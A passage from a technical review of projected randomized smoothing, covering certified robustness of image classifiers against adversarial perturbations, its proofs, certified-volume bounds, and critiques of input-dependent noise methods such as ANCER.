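| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.70 | 6.5 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

The manifold directions were harder to attack than random ones only on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST they were much easier. Off-manifold attacks are nearly as short as unrestricted ones on all three datasets, but so are attacks restricted to any subspace with over 95% of the dimensions. The measurement is compatible with the dimpled model but weak evidence for it.

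Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* that neither the model nor several rival explanations rigorously explain why networks withstand random noise much larger than an adversarial perturbation. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial perturbations for about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations per image, each up to five times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation they had found. At least one changed the answer for only 2.57% of the vulnerable images. At ten times the length of the adversarial perturbation, the share was 40.57%.

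The objection exposes a weakness in the three-dimensional picture. If the boundary were a flat sheet just below an image in three dimensions, a random step five times as long as the distance to it would cross it 40% of the time. In 3,072 dimensions, the same step typically covers only about 9% of that distance in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The dimpled model is consistent with this, since the space off the manifold has thousands of dimensions, but high-dimensional geometry then provides the explanation without needing dimples.

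Recent measurements show that the boundary is close in many directions at once. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues started from a CIFAR-10 test image and found the direction in which the boundary is nearest, then the nearest at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary mostly stayed close between these directions too. An attacker can easily find such a region, but random noise is likely to miss it because less than 2% of the noise's squared length lies in any given 50 of the 3,072 dimensions. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it. Shamir and colleagues had predicted the greater distance, describing such training as a deepening of the dimples. However, Paiton and colleagues did not measure how their 50 directions lie relative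 to the data manifold.

### An attack on low-variance components

Certificates by projection depend on the more specific claim that networks are vulnerable in the directions the projection discards. Pfrommer and colleagues tested this claim by allowing only perturbations in the projection's nullspace. For CIFAR-10, they projected onto the 620 components that hold 99% of the variance. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they used a 95% threshold because its networks resisted such attacks better.

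The attack builds the perturbation from the discarded components. At each step it changes their coefficients in the direction that most increases the network's error. It then solves an optimization problem to bring the perturbation back within the ℓ∞ limit and the valid pixel range without leaving the nullspace. Pfrommer and colleagues compared this attack with an ordinary unrestricted attack and with two kinds of random noise, one drawn uniformly from within the ℓ∞ limit and one from its boundary. The CIFAR-10 comparison used 100 test images.

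The confined attack needed roughly four times the ℓ∞ size to match the unrestricted attack's success rate, but it did far better than either kind of noise at the same size. Even at 32/255 a person could easily recognise the images, so these were adversarial examples in directions that hold almost none of the data's variance.

But by the rule that Godfrey and colleagues found, an attack confined to a random subspace of 2,452 dimensions would need an ℓ∞ size only 1.25 times as large, rather than four times. This suggests that the network was considerably less sensitive to the discarded components than to random directions. However, the confined attack ran for only 5 steps, because the optimization made each step slow, while the unrestricted attack ran for 40. A longer run might well have narrowed the gap. With 100 images, the success rates also have a margin of error of up to about ten percentage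 points.

The experiment also does not show that weights left at their starting values cause the vulnerability. Pfrommer and colleagues had trained the network on images with added Gaussian noise, which has a component in every direction of the input space, so training could change the weights in all of them. The network was still vulnerable. This supports projecting out the discarded directions, whatever made the network sensitive to them.

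### Adversarial examples on the manifold

None of this accounts for adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, such as those Stutz and colleagues found. The theorems of Melamed and colleagues cover only perturbations orthogonal to the data. Haldar and colleagues prove that on-manifold perturbations exist too, but the dimension gap does not cause them. In the experiments of Shamir and colleagues, the average on-manifold attack on CIFAR-10 was only slightly longer than a shift of 8/255 in every pixel value. These perturbations made visible sense, such as one that shortened a plane's wings and recoloured it to look more like a bird.

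Other explanations do not depend on the data manifold. If a network is roughly linear near an image, many tiny changes to the image that push the output the same way add up to a large change in the output, whether they lie on or off the manifold. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists off-manifold inputs among several proposed causes, alongside local linearity, reliance on predictive but fragile patterns, and large weights. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* instead attributes adversarial examples to the high dimension of networks' perceptual manifolds.

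## How projection extends a small certificate without limit

If every image loses its low-variance components before it reaches the network, a perturbation made only of those components has no effect, however sensitive the network is to them. Pfrommer and colleagues recount that in 2018 Bhagoji and colleagues projected inputs onto principal components before classification and found the classifiers more robust to attack, but had no proof. Projected randomized smoothing provides a proof by extending an ordinary smoothing certificate of small radius, obtained after the projection, to perturbations of any length along the discarded directions.

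### The architecture

For the columns of the projection matrix U, Pfrommer and colleagues used the first p principal components of a random subset of the training images. Classification then takes five steps:

1. Compute the p coordinates Uᵀx.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate.
3. Multiply the noisy coordinates by U, which turns them back into an image of the original size.
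4. Run a neural network on this image to get one vote.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and return the class with the most votes.

For CIFAR-10, p was 450, so each image is reduced to 450 numbers, about a seventh of the original 3,072. The third step makes it possible to use an existing network designed for images. Reconstruction degrades the images slightly, so Pfrommer and colleagues trained the network for another 20 passes through the data to adapt it to the degraded images.

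The votes give a certified radius R by the same formula as in ordinary smoothing. But R is a distance in the projected space, so it bounds changes to the p coordinates, while an attacker changes the d pixel values. The certificate still has to be converted into one for the input space.

### Carrying a certificate back through a map

Let π be any map from inputs to some other space, and let g be a classifier that sees only π(x). Then g(x) = h(π(x)) for some function h. Suppose that h gives the same answer everywhere in a region B that contains π(x), and take any other input x′ for which π(x′) is also in B. Then

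g(x′) = h(π(x′)) = h(π(x)) = g(x).

The inputs x′ that satisfy this condition form the preimage of B under π, so a certificate for B also covers that whole preimage. This holds even if π is nonlinear, h involves no noise, and x′ is far from x. For example, a program that uses only the average brightness of a photograph must give the same answer however the pixels are rearranged, even though most rearrangements are very far from the original.

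Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, proved a version of this for classifiers whose answer doesn't change under some group of transformations, such as shifts or rotations. For any such model and any certified region, an input that a transformation can bring into the region has the same answer as the inputs already there. They applied the theorem to point clouds, which are lists of positions that describe a three-dimensional shape. If shifting the whole cloud never changes a classifier's answer and its smoothing radius is r, the extended region contains every perturbation whose length is below r after its average is subtracted. For example, with two points on a line and r = 0.5, moving both points by 1,000 doesn't change the answer. Moving only one of them by 0.6 is also safe, because subtracting the average of 0.3 leaves (0.3, −0.3), which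 has length 0.42.

Subtracting the average from a point cloud is an orthogonal projection whose nullspace is the set of shifts of the whole cloud. Schuchardt and Günnemann proved that for shifts, the extended region is the largest certifiable from the vote share and the invariance alone. For rotations, a strictly larger region can be certified, but in their tests on randomly perturbed and rotated point clouds, the stronger certificate covered no samples that the simple one missed.

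An earlier method carried a much smaller region back to the input space. In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) added the noise at a hidden layer of the network, mainly to save time. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about 8 seconds instead of 12. The layers before the noise form an encoder with Lipschitz constant L, which stretches distances by at most a factor of L. Every input within R/L of x is therefore mapped to within the certified radius R of x's representation and gets the same answer. This argument is correct, and if the encoder preserved all distances, the ball of radius R/L would be the entire preimage of the certified ball. A projection also has L = 1, but it shortens most perturbations. The Lipschitz argument would certify only a ball of radius R and miss all the longer perturbations that the projection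 shortens to R or less.

### The linear case

With π(x) = Uᵀx, the preimage has a simple form. Proposition 1 of Pfrommer and colleagues states that if the classifier has a certificate of radius R at Uᵀx, then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with ‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R. Let h stand for everything that happens after the first step of the architecture. The proof has four lines:

1. g(x + δ) = h(Uᵀ(x + δ)), because the rest of the classifier receives only the p coordinates.
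2. Uᵀ(x + δ) = Uᵀx + Uᵀδ, because the projection is linear.
3. h(Uᵀx + Uᵀδ) = h(Uᵀx), because the shift Uᵀδ is no longer than the certified radius.
4. h(Uᵀx) = g(x), by the definition of g.

(The smoothing formula guarantees the answer only strictly inside its radius, so R should be very slightly smaller than the value from the formula.)

Proposition 2 describes the shape of the certified region. Every perturbation has the form δ = Uβ + v, where β is a list of p numbers and v lies in the nullspace. Since UᵀU is the identity and Uᵀv = 0, Uᵀδ = β. The condition ‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R is therefore equivalent to ‖β‖₂ ≤ R, and v can be any vector in the nullspace. The certified region is thus a p-dimensional ball of radius R extended along the whole nullspace. In three dimensions, it is an infinitely long cylinder when p = 2 and a slab between two parallel planes when p = 1.

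The squared length of a perturbation splits into a part that the projection keeps and a part in the nullspace:

‖δ‖₂² = ‖Uᵀδ‖₂² + ‖δ − UUᵀδ‖₂².

The first term can be at most R², and the second can be arbitrarily large. For CIFAR-10 with p = 450, the certificate limits the perturbation in 450 dimensions and leaves it unrestricted in the other 2,622.

The largest ball centered at x that fits in the region has radius R, because projection never lengthens a perturbation and preserves the full length of one along a column of U. The guarantee against an attacker who can choose any direction is therefore exactly R, as with ordinary smoothing. Pfrommer and colleagues found that the radii in the projected space were very similar to those of ordinary smoothing in the input space, so the gain comes almost entirely from the nullspace.

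The gain may also be small against attackers limited by the ℓ∞ norm. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) showed in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* that a projected classifier with ℓ2 radius R has an ℓ∞ radius of at least R divided by a constant that depends on the projection and lies between √p and √d. For p = 450, d = 3,072 and R = 0.5, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is between 2.3/255 and 6.0/255. It is probably near the lower end for principal components of photographs, because brightening every pixel equally gives the largest possible ℓ2 norm for a given ℓ∞ norm, and the leading components are likely to preserve most of that perturbation.

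The converse that Cohen and colleagues proved also applies in the projected space, so the vote alone cannot certify anything outside the cylinder.

### Inputs far from the data

If v lies in the nullspace, x and x + v have the same p coordinates, so everything after the projection is the same for both, including the probability of each vote. They get the same answer and certified radius, apart from chance variation in a finite vote. Every input therefore gets the answer and certificate of its own projection, UUᵀx, however far it lies from the subspace.

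Projection is meant to extend the certificate without limit in nullspace directions, so the certificate does not detect strange inputs. Borji had to search for images of coloured noise that a network still classified confidently. For a projected classifier, such images exist by construction, because adding a large nullspace pattern to a photograph classified as "cat" changes neither the label nor the certified radius.

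Pfrommer and colleagues also tested this with attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images. After each attack step, they removed the part of the perturbation in the high-variance components. As the permitted ℓ∞ size rose from 8/255 to 16/255 and 32/255, the accuracy of ordinary smoothing fell from 76% to 71% and 59%. The projected classifier stayed at 79% throughout, below its 85.8% accuracy on clean images in the main experiment. Perturbations of this kind cannot change its prediction, so the difference probably comes from using fewer noisy copies, 100 per image, which leads to more abstentions.

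### An example in the plane

Let the input space be the plane and p = 1, with U = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (1, 0.5). The coordinate of x along U is 0.6·1 + 0.8·0.5 = 1.0, and its reconstruction is the point (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the network after the projection outputs A when this coordinate is above 0.7 and B otherwise, and that σ = 0.25. Then 88.5% of the noisy copies of x are classified as A, and the radius is R = 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3. The certified region is the infinite strip of points whose coordinates along U lie between 0.7 and 1.3. The table shows the effect of several perturbations.

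| Perturbation δ | Length | Uᵀδ | Covered by the certificate? | Smoothed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80, −60) | 100 | 0 | yes | A |
| (80.12, −59.84) | about 100 | 0.2 | yes | A |
| 0.4·U = (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 | 0.4 | no | A |
| −0.4·U = (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.4 | −0.4 | no | B |

The first perturbation moves x to (81, −59.5), whose coordinate is 48.6 − 47.6 = 1.0, the same as before. The third lies outside the certified region but does not change the answer, because it moves the input away from the boundary between A and B. One cannot tell from the vote share alone which side the boundary is on, so the certificate has to exclude both directions.

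### What the argument assumes

The second line of the proof uses the same U for x and x + δ. If the system estimated a new subspace for each input, even a tiny difference between the subspaces could invalidate the certificate. In the planar example, if the system used a direction one degree away from U for the perturbed point (81, −59.5), the point's coordinate would change from 1.0 to about 2.75 or −0.75, depending on the direction of the turn. Both values are far outside the certified interval. For a longer perturbation, an even smaller rotation would be enough. Selecting components separately for each image raises the same problem, because a perturbation can affect which components are kept. Pfrommer and colleagues mention a defence of this kind by Bafna and colleagues, which kept only the top frequency components of each image. Tramèr and colleagues later broke it.

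*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) deliberately adapts the noise to each input. The method finds the 500 data points nearest to x, computes their principal components, and adds more noise in the directions in which these neighbours vary most. The certified region is an ellipsoid within the subspace spanned by those components, so it covers natural variation around x but no step at right angles to that subspace. The guarantee also assumes that the noise keeps the shape computed at x. If an attacker submits another point z, a system that looks up the neighbours of z will use a different shape, and the theorem does not relate its answer at z to its answer at x. Niazi and colleagues study natural variation rather than attacks, so a fixed shape is reasonable for their purpose. A single global projection avoids the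 issue because every input goes through the same map.

Awasthi and colleagues proved that adding Gaussian noise before a linear projection gives the same classifier as adding it afterwards within the subspace. If ε is noise of standard deviation σ in every input direction, then Uᵀ(x + ε) = Uᵀx + Uᵀε, and Uᵀε is again independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of the p coordinates. One can therefore put a fixed linear layer in front of any network, smooth the combination in the ordinary way, and use the resulting radius for the whole cylinder. Adding full-dimensional noise to the reconstructed image is also valid, since the input still enters only through Uᵀx, but the network then receives noise with a norm about 2.6 times as large when p = 450. Clipping the noisy pixels to their valid range is harmless after reconstruction, but clipping them before the projection breaks the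 argument because the clipped values depend on the part of x in the nullspace.

Noise confined to a subspace can also be stronger in each direction for the same total length. Awasthi and colleagues kept 200 principal components in each of the three colour channels, which have 1,024 values each, so they could in principle multiply σ by √(1024/200), or 2.26. Half that factor worked best in practice, making σ only 13% larger than in their baseline. When at least 35% of CIFAR-10 images had to be certified at radius 1, the baseline reached about 50% accuracy on clean images, while the projected classifier reached about 65%. The baseline was better at very small radii, where the loss of detail from projection matters more.

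Another approach is to discard noisy copies that look unnatural and count only the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows why this differs from projection. A fixed projection treats the noise around x and around x + δ in the same way, so the usual formula remains valid. Filtering divides the votes by the number of copies kept, which can change as the input moves, so the formula can fail. In the paper's one-dimensional example, σ is 1 and the classifier labels each input by its sign, but the filter keeps only noisy copies above 1 or below −1, where the network's confidence exceeds 90%. At the point −0.1, the leading class has 57.6% of the remaining votes. The usual formula then gives a radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.1.

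The error can be large in practice. Khilji and colleagues examined a published CIFAR-10 classifier that discards noisy copies of an image if the network's confidence is 90% or less. The usual formula appeared to certify 60.07% of images at radius 0.5, but a valid calculation for the same classifier certified only 32.02%, fewer than the 39.17% certified without any filter. For 12 of 128 selected images, they confirmed that the classifier's answer changed within the supposedly certified radius. The usual formula remains valid if the filter keeps a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of all points within a fixed distance of a flat subspace is convex, but the set of points near a curved manifold generally is not.

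The certificate covers only the whole pipeline, including the projection, so it does not hold against an attacker who can feed images directly to the network inside. It also does not hold if the final decision depends partly on a second network that sees the original image. For instance, averaging the scores of a projected and an unprojected classifier would let perturbations in the projection's nullspace affect the decision again.

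An attacker might also tamper with the images used to compute U. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, Li, Lai and Cui (2019) calculated how far such tampering can turn the subspace, measured by the largest angle between the old and new subspaces. In their simplest case, there are no more data points than dimensions, the subspace contains all the points, and the attacker adds multiples of a single pattern to them. Let s be the data's smallest singular value, which measures the data's extent in its weakest direction, and let η be the total size of the change, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The largest possible angle is arcsin(η/s) when η ≤ s. A change of s/2 can turn the subspace by 30°, and any change larger than s can turn it by a right angle. When the subspace has fewer dimensions than the data, the result depends on the singular values just before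 and after the cutoff.

Tampering before the system is built does not invalidate the proof, which holds for any U with orthonormal columns. But it can make the projection discard something useful or keep something that makes the classifier easier to attack. A right angle can result from a minor change, such as swapping the 450th component for the 451st when the two hold almost the same variance. Certificates already issued no longer apply once someone recomputes U, even without tampering.

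Finally, the certified region is unbounded, but only the part within the range of valid images matters in practice. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, none can change by more than 1, so a perturbation between two valid CIFAR-10 images can be no longer than √3072, or about 55. From a uniform mid-grey image, the limit is about 28. The valid part of the region can still extend much further than R, which is usually below 1.

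### Choosing the subspace

A smaller p leaves more directions in the nullspace but degrades the images more. Pfrommer and colleagues recommend making p just large enough to reconstruct the images well, which usually means keeping 95% to 99% of the variance. Their 450 components for CIFAR-10 fall within this range, and they needed only 150 for SVHN, whose images compress better. On CIFAR-10, all the values they tried from 300 upwards gave similar accuracy when the certified region was small, so the exact choice does not seem critical.

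The projected classifier was only slightly less accurate than ordinary smoothing. It correctly classified 85.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 87.8%, and 91.4% of SVHN images, compared with 92.6%. Each figure comes from 500 test images, so the differences amount to ten and six images, and chance could account for much of either.

Since the proof works for any U, one could also choose the subspace at random. Setting p = 0 would put every input in the certified region, but the classifier would get no information about the image and could only guess. The subspace has to preserve the information the network uses to recognise the image, or the vote will be too close to give a useful radius.

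Pfrommer and colleagues compared 450 principal components with 1,500 random directions on CIFAR-10. They gave the random subspace more dimensions because they expected it to reconstruct images poorly, but the principal components still generally produced better certificates. A random subspace of 1,500 dimensions keeps on average 1500/3072, or 49%, of an image's squared length. The projected image is a copy of the original at about half strength, plus a noise-like error of roughly the same length as that copy. Principal components can keep 95% of the variance and still leave 2,856 dimensions in the nullspace, while a random subspace that kept the same share would leave only about 150.

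## How large the certified region is

The certified region extends without limit along the nullspace, so its volume is infinite. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore measure only the part that contains possible images. Subtracting mid-grey from every pixel value puts each of the d values between −½ and ½, and the possible images then fill a cube of volume 1. So the volume of the region inside this cube is the share of all possible images that the certificate covers.

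Volume gives a single number for a region of any shape, and earlier work on regions that are not balls also used it. The radius would not reflect what the projection adds, because the largest ball in the region still has radius R.

### Why balls are so small in high dimension

The largest ball that fits in the cube has radius 0.5. It fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 52% in three and 0.25% in ten. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the share is about 10^−4390. The faces of the cube stay at a distance of 0.5 from its centre, but the corners are √d/2 away, or about 27.7 for CIFAR-10, so almost all of the cube lies outside the ball. In general, a ball of radius R has volume

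π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · R^d.

For even d, Γ(d/2 + 1) is the factorial of d/2, which eventually outgrows everything in the numerator.

Such volumes are easy to misread because increasing the radius by just 1%, from 0.5 to 0.505, multiplies the volume by about 10^13. The side length of a cube with the same volume is easier to interpret. For the ball of radius 0.5, it is 0.037, or about 9.5 brightness steps of 1/255.

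Ordinary smoothing does not compensate for this effect. At a given noise level and vote share, its ℓ2 radius is the same in every dimension, so the volume of the certified ball shrinks toward zero as d grows. For ℓq norms with q above 2, the radius shrinks too. The ℓq norm of a perturbation is the q-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values raised to the power q. Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that the largest certifiable radius in these norms falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/q), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. The result holds for any noise drawn independently for each pixel from the same symmetric, continuous distribution.

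The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of the pixel values. The noise in that sum has standard deviation σ√d, while shifting every pixel by ε moves the sum by εd, so a per-pixel shift of order σ/√d is enough to change the majority vote. With σ = 0.25 and a vote share of 99%, Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 2.7/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.4/255 on ImageNet, which is less than one brightness step. The theorem limits every other noise distribution of the same strength to 8.1/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2/255 on ImageNet.

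The collapse in volume is less severe if the noise level σ grows with the image dimension d. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, point out that typical distances between images grow like √d, and argue that σ has to grow at the same rate. The certified radius would then also grow like √d, which cancels the factorial in the volume formula, so the volume would change only exponentially with d.

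### A lower bound from slices of the cube

Computing the exact volume of the projected classifier's region inside the cube is very hard, so Pfrommer and colleagues prove a lower bound. They start from Vaaler's 1979 theorem that any k-dimensional subspace through the centre of a unit cube intersects it in a slice with k-dimensional volume at least 1. For example, the part of a line through the centre of a unit square that lies inside the square has length 1 if the line is parallel to a side and √2 if it runs along a diagonal.

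The proof then takes four steps:

1. If the cube has side s instead of 1, every length in the slice changes by the factor s, so the slice has volume at least s^k.
2. The slice through x parallel to the nullspace usually misses the centre. Let t be the smallest ℓ∞ norm of any point on this slice, and let x* be a point that attains it. A cube of side s − 2t around x* fits inside the original cube, and the slice passes through its centre. The slice therefore has volume at least (s − 2t)^k.
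3. The region also extends up to a distance R in the p kept dimensions. A step of length R changes no pixel by more than R, so it cannot leave the unit cube if it starts inside a central cube of side 1 − 2R. With s = 1 − 2R and k = d − p, the slice has volume at least (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−p).
4. The kept dimensions are at right angles to the slice, so the volume of the p-dimensional ball multiplies the volume of the slice.

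The result is Theorem 2. If R is at most ½ − t, the certified region has a volume inside the cube of at least

π^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1) · R^p · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−p).

A larger R increases the second factor but reduces the third, because the proof sets aside a wider margin. Since a certificate of radius R also holds for every smaller radius r, one can choose the r that gives the largest bound. Setting the derivative to zero gives p/r = 2(d − p)/(1 − 2r − 2t), so the best choice is

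r* = min(R, p(1 − 2t)/(2d)).

Pfrommer and colleagues give R = 0.5 and t = 0.4 as typical values for natural images. Theorem 2 does not apply directly to that radius, because 0.5 exceeds ½ − t, which is 0.1. With d = 3,072 and p = 450, the best radius is 450 × 0.2/6,144, or about 0.0146. At this radius, the three factors are about 10^−321, 10^−825 and 10^−2013. Their product, about 10^−3160, is 10^1230 times the volume of an ordinary ball of radius 0.5.

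The true volume is probably much larger still. In 450 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.5 has about 10^690 times the volume of one of radius 0.0146, although some of the extra region may lie outside the cube. The margin in the third step is also very cautious, because it allows for a step that changes only one pixel, which a combination of 450 mostly coarse patterns cannot produce.

Shrinking the radius also makes the bound independent of R once R exceeds p(1 − 2t)/(2d). The bound then equals (1 − 2t)^d times a constant, which is about 10^−1012 for CIFAR-10. With t = 0.4 and σ = 0.25, a vote share of 53% is enough to reach this threshold, so a near tie and a unanimous vote give the same volume bound.

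The remaining quantity is the offset t, which depends on the image and the projection but not on the network. It measures how close to grey every pixel can get when only the discarded components change. These components hold mostly fine detail, so changing them cannot turn a large white or black area grey. A photograph with a plain white background will therefore have t close to ½ and a very small volume bound, however robust its classification is.

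### Measured volumes

Pfrommer and colleagues compared five methods, all using the same type of network, on 500 test images from each dataset. For each image, they used 100 noisy copies to choose the class and a million to count the votes. They found t by solving a linear program (an optimization problem with linear constraints). This took about 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 19 seconds per SVHN image, similar to the time needed for the vote.

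The baselines were standard smoothing, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ certificates of Yang and colleagues, and ANCER, which certifies ellipsoids instead of balls. The table shows accuracy on clean images, median certified volume among correctly classified images, and the side length of a cube with that volume.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 volume | CIFAR-10 cube side | SVHN accuracy | SVHN volume | SVHN cube side |
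|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10^−3175 | 0.093 | 91.4% | 10^−1578 | 0.306 |
| Standard smoothing | 87.8% | 10^−4377 | 0.038 | 92.6% | 10^−4280 | 0.040 |
| ANCER, without memory | 87.4% | 10^−3881 | 0.055 | 91.2% | 10^−4031 | 0.049 |
| ℓ1 certificates | 83.8% | 10^−9573 | 0.0008 | 93.0% | 10^−9573 | 0.0008 |
| ℓ∞ certificates | 85.4% | 10^−6102 | 0.010 | 92.6% | 10^−6171 | 0.010 |

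Projected smoothing has by far the largest certified volumes on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, its volume is 1,202 orders of magnitude larger than that of standard smoothing, which corresponds to a cube only about 2.5 times as wide. Standard smoothing would reach the same volume if its median radius rose from about 0.5 to 1.24. On SVHN, the cube is more than seven times as wide, and the radius would have to rise from 0.54 to 4.1.

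The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ rows are of little use for judging the projection. With Gaussian noise, an ℓ∞ certificate covers a cube that fits inside an ordinary smoothing ball, so its volume must be smaller than the ball's. The ℓ1 medians are identical on the two datasets, apparently because more than half the images reached the largest radius the noise allows, about 0.43.

Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the larger gain on SVHN to its images being easier to compress, which let them use 150 components instead of 450. Judging by the formula, this is only part of the explanation. Solving for the offset t from the median volumes gives about 0.40 for CIFAR-10 and 0.30 for SVHN. At a fixed t, the smaller p would account for 635 of the 1,597 orders of magnitude between the two results, and the lower t accounts for the other 962. The two causes are partly linked, because a smaller p leaves a larger nullspace,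 which offers more ways to reduce t.

There are no results for ImageNet. Pfrommer and colleagues expect a much larger gain in volume there, because ordinary balls shrink as the dimension of the input space grows, but the linear program for t did not fit in their computer's memory. They describe the slice by a set of vectors that span the nullspace, which for ImageNet form a matrix with about 150,000 rows and nearly as many columns. In single precision, it takes up about 90 gigabytes. The obstacle seems practical, because the slice can also be described as all points with the same p coordinates as x, which requires only the much smaller matrix U. Checking whether the certificate covers a particular perturbation doesn't require t at all, so accuracy and radius on ImageNet could be measured without solving the linear program.

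### Noise that changes with the input

ANCER was the strongest competitor, but its certificates are not valid in the form that Pfrommer and colleagues tested. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, gave each pixel i its own noise level σᵢ. If the leading class has vote share q, the certificate covers every perturbation with

√(Σᵢ δᵢ²/σᵢ²) ≤ Φ⁻¹(q).

When the noise level varies between pixels, the certified region is an ellipsoid that reaches furthest along the pixels with the most noise. For each test image, ANCER searches for the noise levels that maximize the ellipsoid's volume, while trying to keep its shortest axis at least as long as the best radius obtainable with equal noise in every pixel. On a CIFAR-10 network trained by the method of Cohen and colleagues, the average certified ℓ2 radius rose from 0.72 with fixed noise to 1.45 with ANCER.

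But the vote at x does not constrain the answer at x + δ if the system sets new noise levels there. The same is true of the locally shaped noise of Niazi and colleagues.

Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in the plane for an earlier method that optimizes a single noise level for each input. Suppose the base classifier outputs 1 inside the unit circle and 0 outside it. At the point (50, 0), more noise keeps increasing the apparent radius, because the circle occupies a vanishing part of the plane. With σ = 50, class 0 gets 99.99% of the vote and the formula gives a radius of about 180. This radius would be correct if the system used σ = 50 everywhere. But at the origin, which is only 50 away and so well inside the supposedly certified ball, the search starts from σ = 0.25 and reduces it further, so the system outputs 1.

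In high dimension, even slight variation in the noise level σ between inputs can make certification impossible. For a CIFAR-10 image x with a vote share of 99.9%, Súkeník and colleagues proved that the vote cannot certify any point where σ is below 95.3% of its value at x, however close that point is. For ImageNet, the threshold is 99.4%. The length of Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, rarely differs from σ√d by more than a few per cent, so the distributions for two noise levels 5% apart hardly overlap. A classifier could therefore answer differently on each.

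Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing the noise for each image can make the certificates unsound. To address this, they store past inputs and their certified regions. When a new region overlaps a stored one with a different prediction, the system must adjust or abstain. They found few overlaps in their tests and counted each one as an abstention in their reported results.

Súkeník and colleagues argue that this kind of memory does not solve the problem. The classifier then depends on the order in which images arrive, which an attacker could exploit. Two phones running the same model could also certify contradictory answers unless they share their memories. The smoothing formula becomes unnecessary, because the memory now enforces the guarantee. A system with such a memory could assign a radius of 4 or 5 to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and their regions would still not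 overlap.

Pfrommer and colleagues removed the memory and calculated each ellipsoid as if the system used that image's noise levels everywhere. This credits ANCER with more than it can prove, yet projected smoothing still had the larger median volume by 706 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and 2,453 on SVHN. (At small volumes, ANCER had the higher certified accuracy.)

However, the comparison omits the ellipsoids most similar to the projected region. ANCER can stretch a region only along individual pixels, while a discarded principal component combines many pixels. *RANCER* (Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) rotates the ellipsoid for each image to match the curvature of the network's error, but this again requires a memory. An ellipsoid fixed for the whole dataset, with its long axes along the low-variance components, would need no memory and would approach the projected region as those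 axes grew.

Soundness is also in question in later work. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) use a small network to generate noise levels for each image. They argue that this is sound because the noise depends only on the clean image and so is the same for every perturbed version of it. But a deployed classifier receives only the perturbed image and cannot recover the noise levels generated for the clean one. They also propose learning one noise pattern for the whole dataset, which avoids the problem.

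### Volume and the nearest uncertified point

A certified region can have an enormous volume and still leave an uncertified point close to x. For example, in 100 dimensions, an ellipsoid that reaches 0.1 from x in one direction and 0.3 in the other 99 has about 10^17 times the volume of a ball of radius 0.2 around x, but its nearest uncertified point is only half as far away. The extra volume gives no protection against an attacker who knows the short direction. Hong and colleagues accordingly treat the radius as the guarantee for the worst direction, and describe volume as an auxiliary measure rather than a formal guarantee.

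A classifier can also increase its certified volume by discarding information, so volumes mean little without the accuracy figures. In the experiments on both datasets, certified volumes grew as p fell, and at p = 0 the volume would be 1, the largest possible.

Volume is a more meaningful measure for the projected classifier than these examples suggest. Its radii were similar to those of standard smoothing, so its certified region has a larger volume without extending much less far in the worst direction. The extra volume also lies in directions in which unprotected networks can fail.

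Eiras and colleagues propose a stricter test than comparing volumes. If two classifiers give the same answer at x, one certificate is superior only if its region contains the other's. The projected region contains the ordinary ball exactly when the projected radius is at least as large as the ball's. Even if the radii are similar on average, the projected radius may be smaller for some images, and if it is even slightly smaller, neither region contains the other. Pfrommer and colleagues do not report how many images pass this test. That number would be easier to interpret than the difference in volume because it does not depend on t or on the looseness of the bound.

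*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) credits projected smoothing with a better lower bound on the certified region's volume. Its own method goes back to certifying an ℓ2 radius for the original image, using smoothing in lower-dimensional spaces.

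## What an attacker can still do in the projected space

Projection removes perturbations along the discarded directions, but an attacker can still affect the classifier through the p coordinates that remain. On-manifold adversarial examples work mostly through these coordinates, and off-manifold perturbations that stay within the flat subspace can also use them. The smoothing radius R is the only certified protection against either kind of attack.

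### A ball of ordinary size

Proposition 4 of Pfrommer and colleagues states that if the classifier has a certificate of radius R at Uᵀx, then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ of length at most R, whatever its direction. The proof is short. Projection cannot lengthen a perturbation, so

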